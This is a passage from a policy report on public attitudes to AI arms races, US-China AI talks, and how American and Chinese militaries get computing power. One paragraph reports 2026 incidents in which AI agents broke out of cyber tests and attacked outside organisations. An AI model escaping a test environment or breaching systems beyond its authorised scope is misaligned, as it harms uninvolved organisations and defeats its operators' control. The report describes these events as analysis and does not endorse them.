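These are group averages, so within each group the people who worry most about China may still be the most eager to lead. But the pattern is a reason to doubt that news of Chinese progress automatically creates support for a race.

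The measured strength of feeling also depends on how pollsters ask. According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. That is far above Pew's 43%, but 6 is only just past the middle of the scale. When asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, 72% again gave 6 or more, and 38% gave the maximum.

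RAND found that people who were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership, but were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. Its analysts inferred that this worry comes more from general attitudes to China than from fears about AI. If so, the worry could grow during a trade dispute even if Chinese laboratories made no progress. Both organisations measured fear of a rival, but neither asked whether people would support export controls or a treaty.

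### Telling people that others are building

The political scientist Charli Carpenter found in 2013 that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, suspected that their answers depended on the circumstances they had in mind. In experiments he published in 2016, Americans became more willing to develop such weapons when they read that other countries or non-state groups were developing them, so fear of a rival and fear of wider spread both raised support for building them.

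Carpenter objected that the experiments showed the effect of framing, meaning the context a questioner supplies. Horowitz largely agreed in his reply, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), accepting that opinion varies with the frame and that support rises when autonomous weapons seem more necessary. The two still disagreed about some survey methods.

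Carpenter's objection is serious for anyone studying whether autonomous weapons offend the public conscience, because giving respondents a reason for the weapons biases their answers. It matters less here, since officials who cite a rival also give voters a reason to support the weapons, as Horowitz did with his respondents. But unlike those respondents, voters usually hear from opponents too, which may make the argument much less persuasive.

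*AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) returned to the question with 2,500 American respondents, at a time when people knew AI better and the world seemed less stable. Telling respondents that rivals were already developing lethal autonomous weapons again raised support for them, and so did telling them that allies were. Few Americans are likely to fear an ally's weapons, so fear probably isn't the whole explanation. Hearing that friendly democracies are building a weapon may make it seem more acceptable, or inevitable.

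DiGiuseppe and colleagues also asked about international cooperation, so their study comes closest to directly testing how fear of a rival affects support for arms limits. They found that competition from other countries did not influence support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. This suggests that a government can win support for a weapon by pointing to a rival without turning the public against limits on it. The two opinions are compatible, just as a state in a stag hunt may arm because it fears a rival but still prefer that both hold back.

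When people consider a fight, it may matter little to them whether the enemy is a state or a terrorist group. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, and what respondents read about the risk of hitting the wrong target. The type of enemy had no significant effect on support for using autonomous weapons. Information about targeting risk changed support in much the same way in all four countries. Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall.

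This does not contradict the American experiments. Both enemies that Rosendorf and his colleagues described were dangerous, so comparing them cannot show what happens when a threat first appears. They also asked about using a weapon, which is a different decision from developing it or agreeing to ban it.

### The "27%" in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested warnings about the race itself in a report for the Center for the Governance of AI (2019). In 2018 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 Americans for them. Everyone read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. About a quarter of the sample read nothing more, and the rest read one of three messages:

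- **Nationalist.** Some American leaders want much more investment to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo from a national security official compares China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- **War risks.** The two countries may rush to deploy military AI that they do not fully understand or control, and the result could be a catastrophic accident. Elon Musk warns that competition over AI is the most likely cause of a third world war.
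- **Common humanity.** The same warning about accidents, but with a quotation from Stephen Hawking, who thought AI could be civilisation's worst event and that careful management could make it a force for good.

Respondents then rated two statements from 2 (strongly agree) to −2 (strongly disagree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The average scores below are calculated from the published answers and count each "don't know" as an average answer, as Zhang and Dafoe did.

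| Message | Agree with investing more | Average score | Agree with cooperating | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 0.61 | 48.5% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 47.8% | 0.54 | 45.9% | 0.46 |
| War risks | 46.1% | 0.45 | 50.3% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 0.60 | 51.2% | 0.60 |

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of the Center for the Governance of AI's report, contains the result that people quote, which is that the message about war risks reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%. This figure is the fall in the average score, from 0.61 to 0.45. The share of people who agreed fell by about three percentage points, while the share who disagreed rose from 14% to 20%.

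The warning lowered the average score by about a sixth of a point on a scale that spans four points. A percentage change in this score means very little, because its size depends on where zero falls on the scale. If the same answers had been numbered from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, or less than 5%.

Even that estimate is uncertain. With about 500 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.14 points either way, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Zhang and Dafoe also made six comparisons, testing three messages on two statements. If none of the messages had any effect, the chance of at least one comparison appearing significant at the usual 5% level would still be about one in four.

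The common humanity message makes the finding harder to interpret. It contained the same paragraph about accidents as the war risks message and differed only in its quotation, yet it hardly changed readers' support for investment. Perhaps Musk's talk of a world war frightened readers more than Hawking's remark did, or perhaps Hawking's optimism offset the warning. The difference in support could also be due to chance.

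The nationalist message did not raise support for investment. Support for both statements was slightly lower among people who read it, but the difference could be due to chance. This seems to conflict with Horowitz's result, but everyone in Zhang and Dafoe's survey had already read an opening sentence about an arms race with China, so the message may have added little to their fear. The experiment therefore does not show that talk of a rival has no effect.

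No message significantly raised support for cooperation either. Many people wanted both cooperation and investment, and the correlation between answers to the two statements was only −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one always went with opposition to the other. Among readers of the war risks message, the correlation was −0.12, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's appendix. Those readers seem to have been slightly more likely to see the two as alternatives.

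The Center for the Governance of AI also reports that 29% of people who favoured cooperation favoured more investment as well. That figure is hard to reconcile with a correlation near zero. About 48% of the whole sample favoured investment, so if the two opinions were almost unrelated, close to half of the people who favoured cooperation should have favoured investment too. The correlation is probably more reliable.

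Respondents who supported cooperation in this survey did not necessarily support arms limits, because the examples they read were joint research and common safety standards, which a country could adopt without giving up any weapons. A separate set of questions dealt more directly with arms limits. Some respondents read that lethal autonomous weapons could spare soldiers but might lead to mass violence, since armies and terrorists could easily make them in bulk. When asked about the challenge of banning the use of these weapons, 58% thought it was very important for governments and companies to manage that challenge carefully, and another 20% thought it was somewhat important.

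Far fewer expected China to cooperate. Only 23% put the chance of US-Chinese cooperation on a ban above 60%, while 37% put it below 40%. People who think a ban is important may still oppose signing one if they expect the other side to cheat. Inspections might therefore win more support than further warnings about the weapons, though inspectors would struggle to verify much of what matters in military AI.

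### Fear of AI itself

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) found that people who think AI is dangerous are less likely to want it kept out of the armed forces, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for the study in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

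Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents also indicated how far they thought AI would cause unemployment, take control of their lives away from them, help parties manipulate voters, or threaten humanity's existence. The researchers then estimated how each opinion was related to support for military AI, holding the others constant.

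| One point more on the scale for | Change in support for military AI |
|---|---|
| Benefits of AI to society | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use military force | +0.17 |
| Risks of AI to society | +0.10 |
| Confidence in the international order | +0.10 |
| Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions | −0.01 |

People who fear AI more tend to support its military uses slightly more, which is the opposite of the restraint that some hope alarm about AI will produce. If two people differed by three points in their fear of AI but were otherwise alike, the more fearful one would score about 0.3 points higher in support for military uses.

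Jungherr and colleagues suggest that the security dilemma may explain this result. If AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, and other states are already developing it for war, a worried person may conclude that their own country needs it too. They also suggest that people who rate the risks highly may simply think AI matters or know more about it. They acknowledge that one survey is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because respondents were not asked what they thought rivals were doing.

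Another possible explanation is that some people tend to choose high numbers whatever the question. The researchers had expected people with more confidence in the international order to support military AI less, but they supported it more, and the association was as strong as the one for fear of AI. A tendency to choose high numbers would help explain both associations. It cannot be the whole explanation, because moral opposition to autonomous killing, which was also measured with agree-or-disagree questions, had almost no association with overall support.

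Fear of particular rivals mattered even less in this survey. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, each extra point of distrust in Russia was associated with only 0.04 or 0.05 points more support for military AI. The most and least trusting respondents would therefore differ by at most about 0.3 points. Trust in China made no clear difference anywhere, including Taiwan and the United States. However, distrust is an imperfect measure of fear, since many people may distrust Russia without thinking about its drones.

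Fear that a weapon will make mistakes is different from fear of AI in general, and it does seem to reduce support for autonomous weapons. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an earlier American experiment, found that support depended strongly on whether people believed these weapons were more error-prone than systems with human operators. Rosendorf and his colleagues found a similar effect of targeting risk in their four countries. A campaign for limits would probably do better to warn about targeting mistakes, such as hitting a school bus, than about human extinction. The evidence also suggests that support for autonomous weapons could grow if armed forces showed convincingly that the weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

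The public would be most sympathetic to a limit on fully autonomous killing. This was the least popular of the six uses Jungherr and colleagues studied in every country, although its average rating fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. People with moral objections to machines making life-and-death decisions were clearly less supportive of this use, but their objections hardly affected their view of military AI as a whole. People who disapprove of a weapon may still not want a treaty against it, particularly if rivals might keep theirs.

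### The missing experiment on nonproliferation

No published experiment appears to have tested whether drawing people's attention to an AI threat changes their support for nonproliferation. The studies above measure views on building weapons, using them or cooperating with a rival. *Is Morality a Convenience?*, a newer study on the programme of an April 2026 academic conference, varies how threatened Americans feel, but it measures whom they hold morally responsible for civilian deaths in AI-enabled warfare.

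The study would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about Chinese military AI, a terrorist group with a stolen model, an AI system that escaped its operators' control, or something unrelated. They would then ask separately about chip export controls, protection of model weights, limits on American forces and more military spending, because people who favour "controlling AI" could have very different policies in mind.

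A survey experiment on nuclear agreements offers a loose analogy. In January 2022 YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear activities in exchange for sanctions relief. It also asked about AUKUS, the plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, which some experts fear could set a precedent for other countries to divert nuclear material. Respondents then read arguments for and against both agreements and answered again. One group read arguments about security, and the others read arguments about alliances, trust or the agreements' merits.

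Support for the Iran deal fell by seven percentage points on average, while opposition rose by three and the share who were unsure rose by four. The kind of argument, security or otherwise, made no measurable difference. Supporters also seem to have been easier to sway than opponents. Among people who read about the deal's merits, 30% of the original supporters changed their answer, compared with 20% of the opponents. Only arguments about alliances changed opinions of the submarine plan.

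The same respondents ranked five nuclear threats. Almost half (48%) put the spread of nuclear weapons to other states last, below the nuclear capabilities of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. They seemed to worry more about particular countries than about proliferation itself. If they think about AI in the same way, a government would find it easier to win public support for chip controls as a measure against China than as a way to stop AI from spreading in general.

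But the analogy with the Iran deal is weak in several ways. Every group in the experiment read both sides of the argument, and there was no control group that read nothing, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of a frightening message. Many Americans had also already taken partisan sides on the deal, and it required concessions to an adversary, which export controls on chips do not. Finally, model weights can be copied in minutes, unlike enriched uranium.

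### A nonproliferation strategy built around terrorists

People who write AI strategy have put fear of spread at the centre of their case, even though pollsters have hardly studied it. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the military contractor Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Its nonproliferation chapters start from the danger that a small group could use AI to engineer a virus or attack a power grid. Hendrycks and his co-authors took the controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as their model and proposed three kinds of protection:

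- **Compute security.** Governments would keep track of advanced chips and license their sale. Software built into the chips could report their location or stop them from working in the wrong hands.
- **Information security.** AI companies would protect model weights against spies, thieves and disloyal employees.
- **AI security.** Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, and would check the identity of users with a legitimate need for sensitive help, such as biologists.

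Protecting model weights would address the threat from terrorists more directly than tracking chips would. A terrorist group does not need to train a leading model if it can steal or download one, and it can run the model on a modest number of chips. The buyers who need tens of thousands of chips are states and large companies. A Chinese official could therefore reasonably suspect that a chip register presented as a counterterrorism measure was really aimed at China, especially since Washington cited Chinese military use when it restricted chip sales in 2022.

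Hendrycks and his co-authors thought China would share the United States' interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, much as the Soviet Union cooperated with the United States against the spread of nuclear weapons. Chinese help would be essential, because several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and no government can recall a dangerous model's weights once they are on the internet. The nuclear precedent is a good one, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also allowed the two superpowers to keep their own arsenals, and they went on enlarging them for years.

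Hendrycks and his co-authors likewise paired nonproliferation with a build-up, and wanted the United States to make more of its own chips and drones. They relied more on sabotage than on a treaty to restrain bids for superintelligence. Under what they called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", any state that sought a decisive lead would have to expect rivals to attack its project, perhaps by damaging its software or data centres. They opposed a secret American crash programme partly because China would see it as a bid for dominance. They took the security dilemma seriously, but sabotage would require each side to maintain access to the other's networks, which the other could easily take for preparations for an attack.

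### The incidents of 2026 and the US-China dialogue

Several events in 2026 gave officials new reasons to fear AI itself. In the spring, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's error. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cyber test and into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

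On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The announcement followed a summer in which AI systems had attacked companies that nobody meant to attack, and a channel for discussing incidents is a natural response to such attacks.

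It is much less certain whether the two governments would have agreed to talk without the incidents. American and Chinese officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two governments promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Some Chinese officials had also privately shown interest in AI arms control. The 2026 summit also covered trade, so the dialogue may have been part of a wider bargain. The incidents probably made the dialogue easier to agree on, but no public record shows that they caused it.

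The two governments use different names for the dialogue. Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and says both sides agreed to the term. In its statement of 26 September, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", although it said it valued Washington's use of the other name. The difference could matter when they set the agenda, because talks about superintelligence might never cover the drones, targeting software and cyber tools that the two armed forces are buying now, while talks about AI in general could.

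As of early October 2026, the next exchange was due by November, and the announcement had not changed American policy on building. Within days of the announcement, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

An incident channel is a confidence-building measure, not an arms limit or a form of nonproliferation, but it could still be useful. If AI agents that an American company was testing broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials could use the channel to ask whether the break-in was an attack before deciding how to respond. American officials would need to find out quickly what the company had done, and Chinese officials would have to judge whether to believe them.

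## How armed forces and intelligence agencies obtain computing power

The US-China dialogue has not limited what either military may build, but American officials say a shortage of compute already limits theirs. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in 2026 that he was more worried at the time about keeping up with American troops' demand for AI than about the adversary, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*.

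American agencies have five main ways to get compute.

| Channel | Who controls the capacity | Who pays | Who else may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-owned data centres | The agency that owns them | Congress, mainly through purchasing and construction budgets | Other federal agencies, if the owner agrees |
| Rented commercial cloud | The agency, within the supplier's terms | Mostly the agency's operating budget | Civilian customers, except in facilities built for classified work |
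| Private data centres on military land | The company that leases the land | The company, which also pays rent | The company's civilian customers |
| Shared federal science computing | The Department of Energy | Congress, sometimes with companies | University and company scientists, except on classified machines |
| Legal compulsion | The president, or officials acting for the president | The agency that places the order | Civilian customers, after the order has taken its share |

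### Why officials call compute a bottleneck

Stanley's evidence came from the war with Iran. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, in strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days. He said that network use had quadrupled and that AI agents were handling 894 million tokens a day. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

The token figure amounts to only about 10,000 a second. Processing them with a 100-billion-parameter model would take roughly 2,000 trillion operations a second, and one modern AI chip can perform about 1,000 trillion. Chips that run language models seldom get near their top speed, so the work might take a few dozen of them, or a few hundred if the models were ten times larger.

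That estimate leaves out image analysis and, as a daily average, doesn't show demand during the busiest hours. Military chips are also harder to share than civilian ones. An unclassified office cannot use an idle chip on a top-secret network, and a commander overseas may need chips nearby in case an enemy cuts the link home. The shortage may therefore be due more to where the chips are than to how many the department has.

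Like Hegseth's point about commercial progress, Stanley's explanation would hold even if the PLA stopped buying, so it too suggests parallel modernisation.

### Government-owned data centres and the AI Arsenal request

An agency that owns its data centre decides what runs there and who may enter. It also has to pay for the building, the power supply and the chips before it can use them, and replace the chips every few years.

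For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for $29.5 billion for its "AI Arsenal initiative". According to budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop, officials want to build hardened data centres at several sites and fill them with an "initial fleet" of AI chips and supercomputers. The buildings would meet the standard for a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, a space secured against eavesdropping where staff can handle the most closely held secrets. A Pentagon official said the new infrastructure would also support AI elsewhere in the federal government.

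Some reports give a total of $46 billion, which is the figure for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" in the Department of War's overview of its request. The Russian state news agency РИА Новости links the two numbers most clearly in *Пентагон запрашивает средства на создание единой ИИ-инфраструктуры*, which breaks the total into three parts based on the American budget documents.

| Part of the request | Amount |
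|---|---|
| Supercomputers and AI chips | $29.5 billion |
| Building and upgrading data centres, with their cooling, power and secure rooms | $12.3 billion |
| Modular data centres, cabling and encryption equipment | $4.2 billion |
| Total | $46.0 billion |

РИА Новости, a Russian state agency, is not an ideal source for the Pentagon's budget, but the parts it lists add up to the Pentagon's own total. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* independently found the smallest part in the department's procurement budget. The passage that DefenseScoop quoted includes data centre construction in the AI Arsenal, while РИА Новости counts it separately. Either way, the $29.5 billion is very probably part of the $46 billion.

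The department justified the larger sum mainly on grounds of efficiency, saying that its units waste money by buying "fragmented, disconnected" clusters of chips as the need arises. It wants to replace them with a central site for training models, regional centres beside the main military commands in the United States and abroad, and containers of chips that troops can move. The name "sovereign" is slightly misleading, because some of the money would go to facilities that contractors own and run.

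If an AI chip and its share of the server cost about $50,000, $29.5 billion would buy roughly 590,000 chips. That is more than a thousand times as many as Stanley's wartime token count seems to require. The department must therefore be planning for much heavier use, including training its own models, or for demand that its officials have not described publicly.

### What Congress has done with the request

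By 19 November 2026 Congress had provided none of the $46 billion. The administration had put all of it into the separate $350 billion reconciliation bill, which had not passed. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a bill of that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

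Rogers thought a smaller bill might still pass, but only to cover the budget shortfall from operations in Venezuela and Iran. Alabama Daily News reported that he wanted to use the $60 billion in the House's July outline to rebuild munitions stocks and pay for those operations. Spending on AI data centres would have to compete with munitions for a share of that money.

The regular budget is no more promising. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the ordinary defence bill. Its summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists $40.6 billion for multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for missile defence and $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters, which leaves about $13 billion. Nothing in the published highlights suggests that the remainder would go to AI infrastructure, and even if all of it did, the Pentagon would get less than a third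 of the $46 billion it asked for. Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request* reported that the committee also cut shipbuilding and research to make room for what it moved. Finding another $46 billion would have required much deeper cuts.

Senators objected to the funding method as well as the amount. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they pointed out that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous year's reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. They also argued that defence programmes need steady funding and that one-time money does not continue when Congress keeps the government open with a stopgap bill.

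Such a stopgap was in force that autumn until 11 December, and it held military construction largely to the previous year's level, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*. Funding at the previous year's level would provide nothing for the new equipment line that Defence Blog found, because that line had received no money in either of the two previous years. Emil Michael said in Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds* that without the reconciliation money, "we just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast."

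### Rented commercial cloud

For now, the armed forces rely heavily on companies that already have data centres. In December 2022 the Pentagon signed cloud contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, together worth up to $9 billion. Each military office orders what it needs, and the companies own and maintain the machines. Unclassified work can run in facilities much like those that civilian customers use. For secret work, the companies run separate facilities that only cleared government users can access, so civilian customers such as hospitals cannot rent that capacity even when it is idle.

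The May 2026 agreements for classified networks added AI models and chips to this arrangement. The agreements were with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some supply mainly computing power, others supply mainly models, and a few can supply both.

Renting computing capacity is quicker than building it, but the money usually comes from a different budget with more competing demands. Military commands buy most of their AI software from operations and maintenance budgets, which also pay for training and repairs (Lackey, 2026, *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*). Cloud rental is often paid for from the same budgets. By May, the Iran war had cost $29 billion on the Pentagon's incomplete count, and the navy was already cutting exercises and flying hours. In June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion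 in emergency money, but set aside none of it specifically for AI software.

Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells planning software to the Pentagon, and he acknowledges that it would gain from the dedicated funding he wants. His description of the accounts still shows that a command may have to give up flying hours to pay for its AI. The $46 billion request would do little for a command that had chips but no money for the software to run on them.

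### The intelligence agencies' chips

Intelligence agencies also use owned and rented compute. The National Security Agency opened a large data centre in Utah in the early 2010s, and the CIA signed a cloud contract worth about $600 million with Amazon in 2013. In 2020 the CIA chose five companies for a much larger successor contract that serves the other agencies too.

A newer plan would reportedly spend about $9 billion on AI chips for the intelligence agencies. This is separate from the Pentagon's cloud contracts, which also have a $9 billion ceiling. The chip figure is hard to check because the government publishes its total intelligence budget but keeps nearly all the details secret. In fiscal 2024, Congress gave $76.5 billion to the National Intelligence Program, which covers most civilian and national intelligence work. A $9 billion purchase would equal about 12% of that, a large share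 for one kind of equipment.

The House's July outline included $13 billion for intelligence. That would be enough to pay for the chips, but the sum may be unrelated to their cost. Whatever the final amount, the agencies themselves would control them, and outsiders would probably learn little about how heavily the chips were used.

### Private data centres on military land

The US armed forces own a lot of land, some of it close to power lines. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to identify suitable sites on its bases and lease them to data centre developers. That October the Air Force invited bids for about 3,100 acres on five bases, including Edwards in California and Robins in Georgia. The Army followed with a wider call for ideas. By June 2026 it had received 200 proposals and was moving ahead with data centres and improvements to its factories, according to *The Army wants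 to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026).

Under the main law on leasing military land, a military department chooses the tenant and must receive at least the land's fair market value. The tenant can pay in cash or partly in kind, for example by maintaining buildings or supplying electricity on the base. The tenant normally finances the data centre and rents its computing capacity to any paying customer.

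A data centre on a base may therefore do little or no military work. The service gets guaranteed access only if it negotiates for it, in the lease or a separate contract. A foreign analyst could easily count the whole building as military compute, yet miss a commercial data centre elsewhere that serves a classified network.

### The Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy runs 17 national laboratories and several of the world's fastest supercomputers. In November 2025 Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which directs the department to combine the laboratories' computers and scientific data in a single platform for AI research. The order gave the department 270 days to show that the platform could work on at least one scientific problem. The mission's aims include national security, scientific discovery and energy.

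The secretary of energy runs the platform, and Congress pays for most of it through the department's budget. Companies contribute too. Nvidia and Oracle, for example, agreed to help build a system with 100,000 AI chips at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. University and company scientists can apply for time on the open machines, and experts review many of the applications.

The military part of this system is older than the Genesis Mission. Three of the laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) design and maintain nuclear weapons and simulate them on classified supercomputers. El Capitan, at Livermore, is one of the most powerful. It is mainly used to check that old warheads still work without detonating them, so a general could not simply book time on it to run a targeting model.

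Genesis could still help the armed forces indirectly. A better model of materials might lead to a lighter battery or a tougher missile casing, whoever ran the research. But Genesis is probably the least important of the five channels for everyday military AI, because it prioritizes scientific projects over the steady work of answering staff questions or sorting drone video.

### The Defense Production Act

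The president can also compel companies to serve the military. The Defense Production Act of 1950 dates from the Korean War, when the government wanted factories to make weapons before consumer goods. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes moving up a queue from the broader powers to compel contracts and allocate supplies. For an AI buyer, they would work as follows:

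1. **Priority-rated orders.** The buyer marks its order with a rating, and the supplier must deliver on time even if other customers have to wait. The supplier passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so a rated order for a server also moves up the queue for memory chips.
2. **Compelled contracts.** The government can require a company to accept a contract that it would have preferred to refuse. It still pays for what it receives.
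3. **Allocation.** The president can decide how a scarce product is divided between users. Officials could order a chip maker to reserve part of its output for the military, or set the largest amount that anyone may use for a particular purpose.

Suppose a supplier can deliver 1,000 chips a week and has civilian orders for 5,000. The Pentagon then places a rated order for 2,000. If it needs the chips within two weeks, it takes the supplier's whole output for those weeks, and the civilian customers wait two weeks longer. If it can wait seven weeks, the supplier can serve its existing customers first. A rated order therefore delays other customers only when capacity is short and the deadline is close. The law protects the supplier from damages claims if obeying a rated order makes its other deliveries late.

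Allocation is a much stronger power. During the Korean War the government used it to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, found that governments have hardly used it since. To control a material throughout the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the military could not otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting civilian supply.

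| Power | Use for AI so far |
|---|---|
| Requiring information | President Biden used it in 2023 to make companies report on powerful models and large computing clusters. Trump revoked the order in 2025 |
| Priority-rated orders | The Pentagon uses them regularly, including for software and IT services, but does not publish how many cover AI compute |
| Compelled contracts | Hegseth threatened Anthropic with compulsion in 2026 but issued no order |
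| Allocation | No known use to obtain AI compute, though it could have supported a demand on Anthropic |

The Pentagon places hundreds of thousands of rated orders a year under the Defense Production Act, and most attract no attention. If it has moved ahead of civilian buyers for AI chips, it has probably done so through such orders, and outsiders would find it hard to tell. Congress has to keep renewing the Act. The extension in force during the Anthropic dispute ran only through September 2026, so any later order would need another renewal.

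### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts within 180 days. A supplier that accepts this wording cannot forbid a use that the law allows. Anthropic's contract forbade two such uses, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had originally agreed to this. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, and gave him until that Friday to drop the restrictions. He warned that he might otherwise use the Defense Production Act.

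The law was unclear, and how it applied depended on what Hegseth wanted. If he wanted Anthropic's model Claude without the contractual restrictions, he could argue that he was asking for the same product on different terms. The Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of its service and that it did not sell an unrestricted version to anyone. By default, a company may refuse a rated order for something it does not supply. Rozenshtein thought neither side was certain to win, but that the Act's broad wording on allocation arguably favoured the government.

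Hegseth would have a weaker case for making Anthropic retrain Claude so that it no longer refused such work, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. When the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones in 2015 and 2016, a magistrate judge in New York turned it down, though the government was relying on an older law that gave it less explicit power. Forced retraining would also raise the unsettled question of whether a company's choices in training a model are protected speech.

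The government's position was also awkward because it was threatening to call Anthropic a danger to the supply chain while claiming that the military needed its model badly enough to compel access. But Hegseth did not have to win in court if the threat alone persuaded the company to give in.

Anthropic did not give in, and Hegseth did not issue an order. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth moved to designate it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's ban and the designation. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. The two interim rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies. They did not settle how far the Defense Production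 Act reaches. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using the company's Mythos model.

The dispute was about the terms on which the military could use a model, not about chips, so it gives little guidance on whether officials would take compute away from civilian customers. It does show why government-owned data centres would not make the Pentagon fully independent. An agency with half a million chips still needs models to run on them, and the best model may belong to a company that sets conditions on its use. Using models with published weights is one way to avoid such conditions, and Stanley counted developers of these models among the department's new suppliers.

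### China's channels

China's armed forces appear to use similar channels, but the state plays a larger role and there is much less public evidence. Some military institutions build and own their machines. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology designed the Tianhe supercomputers, two of which were the fastest in the world when they appeared in 2010 and 2013. The government installed them in national supercomputing centres in Tianjin and Guangzhou, where universities and companies could use them too.

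Like the American national laboratories, these centres mix civilian science with state work. Central and local governments pay for most of them. The US Commerce Department put the Tianjin and Guangzhou centres on its trade blacklist in 2015, citing nuclear weapons work. In 2021 it added four more centres and some chip designers, saying that members of this group supported China's military modernisation. The listings show what American officials believed, but not how much of the machines' time went to the PLA.

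China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to let the armed forces benefit from civilian technology, and civilian industry from military research. The country's 2017 AI plan called for the two sides to share research platforms. The PLA publishes requests and lets suppliers compete, which it would have less reason to do if it could use any Chinese data centre it wanted, as some American accounts of the policy assume.

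China does have strong legal powers it could use. Its 2010 law on national defence mobilisation allows the state to requisition civilian property and facilities, with compensation, when ordinary reserves are not enough. Its 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support intelligence work. Both laws are broader than the Defense Production Act in some respects, and a Chinese company would find it much harder to challenge an order in court than Anthropic did. There is no well-documented case of the PLA using either law to obtain AI compute.

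Since 2022 the Chinese government has been building a national computing network, with eight regional hubs, that sends work from the crowded east to the west, where power is cheaper. Officials want customers to be able to use spare capacity wherever it is. The network mainly serves civilian customers, but it could probably move a military laboratory's work between cities too.

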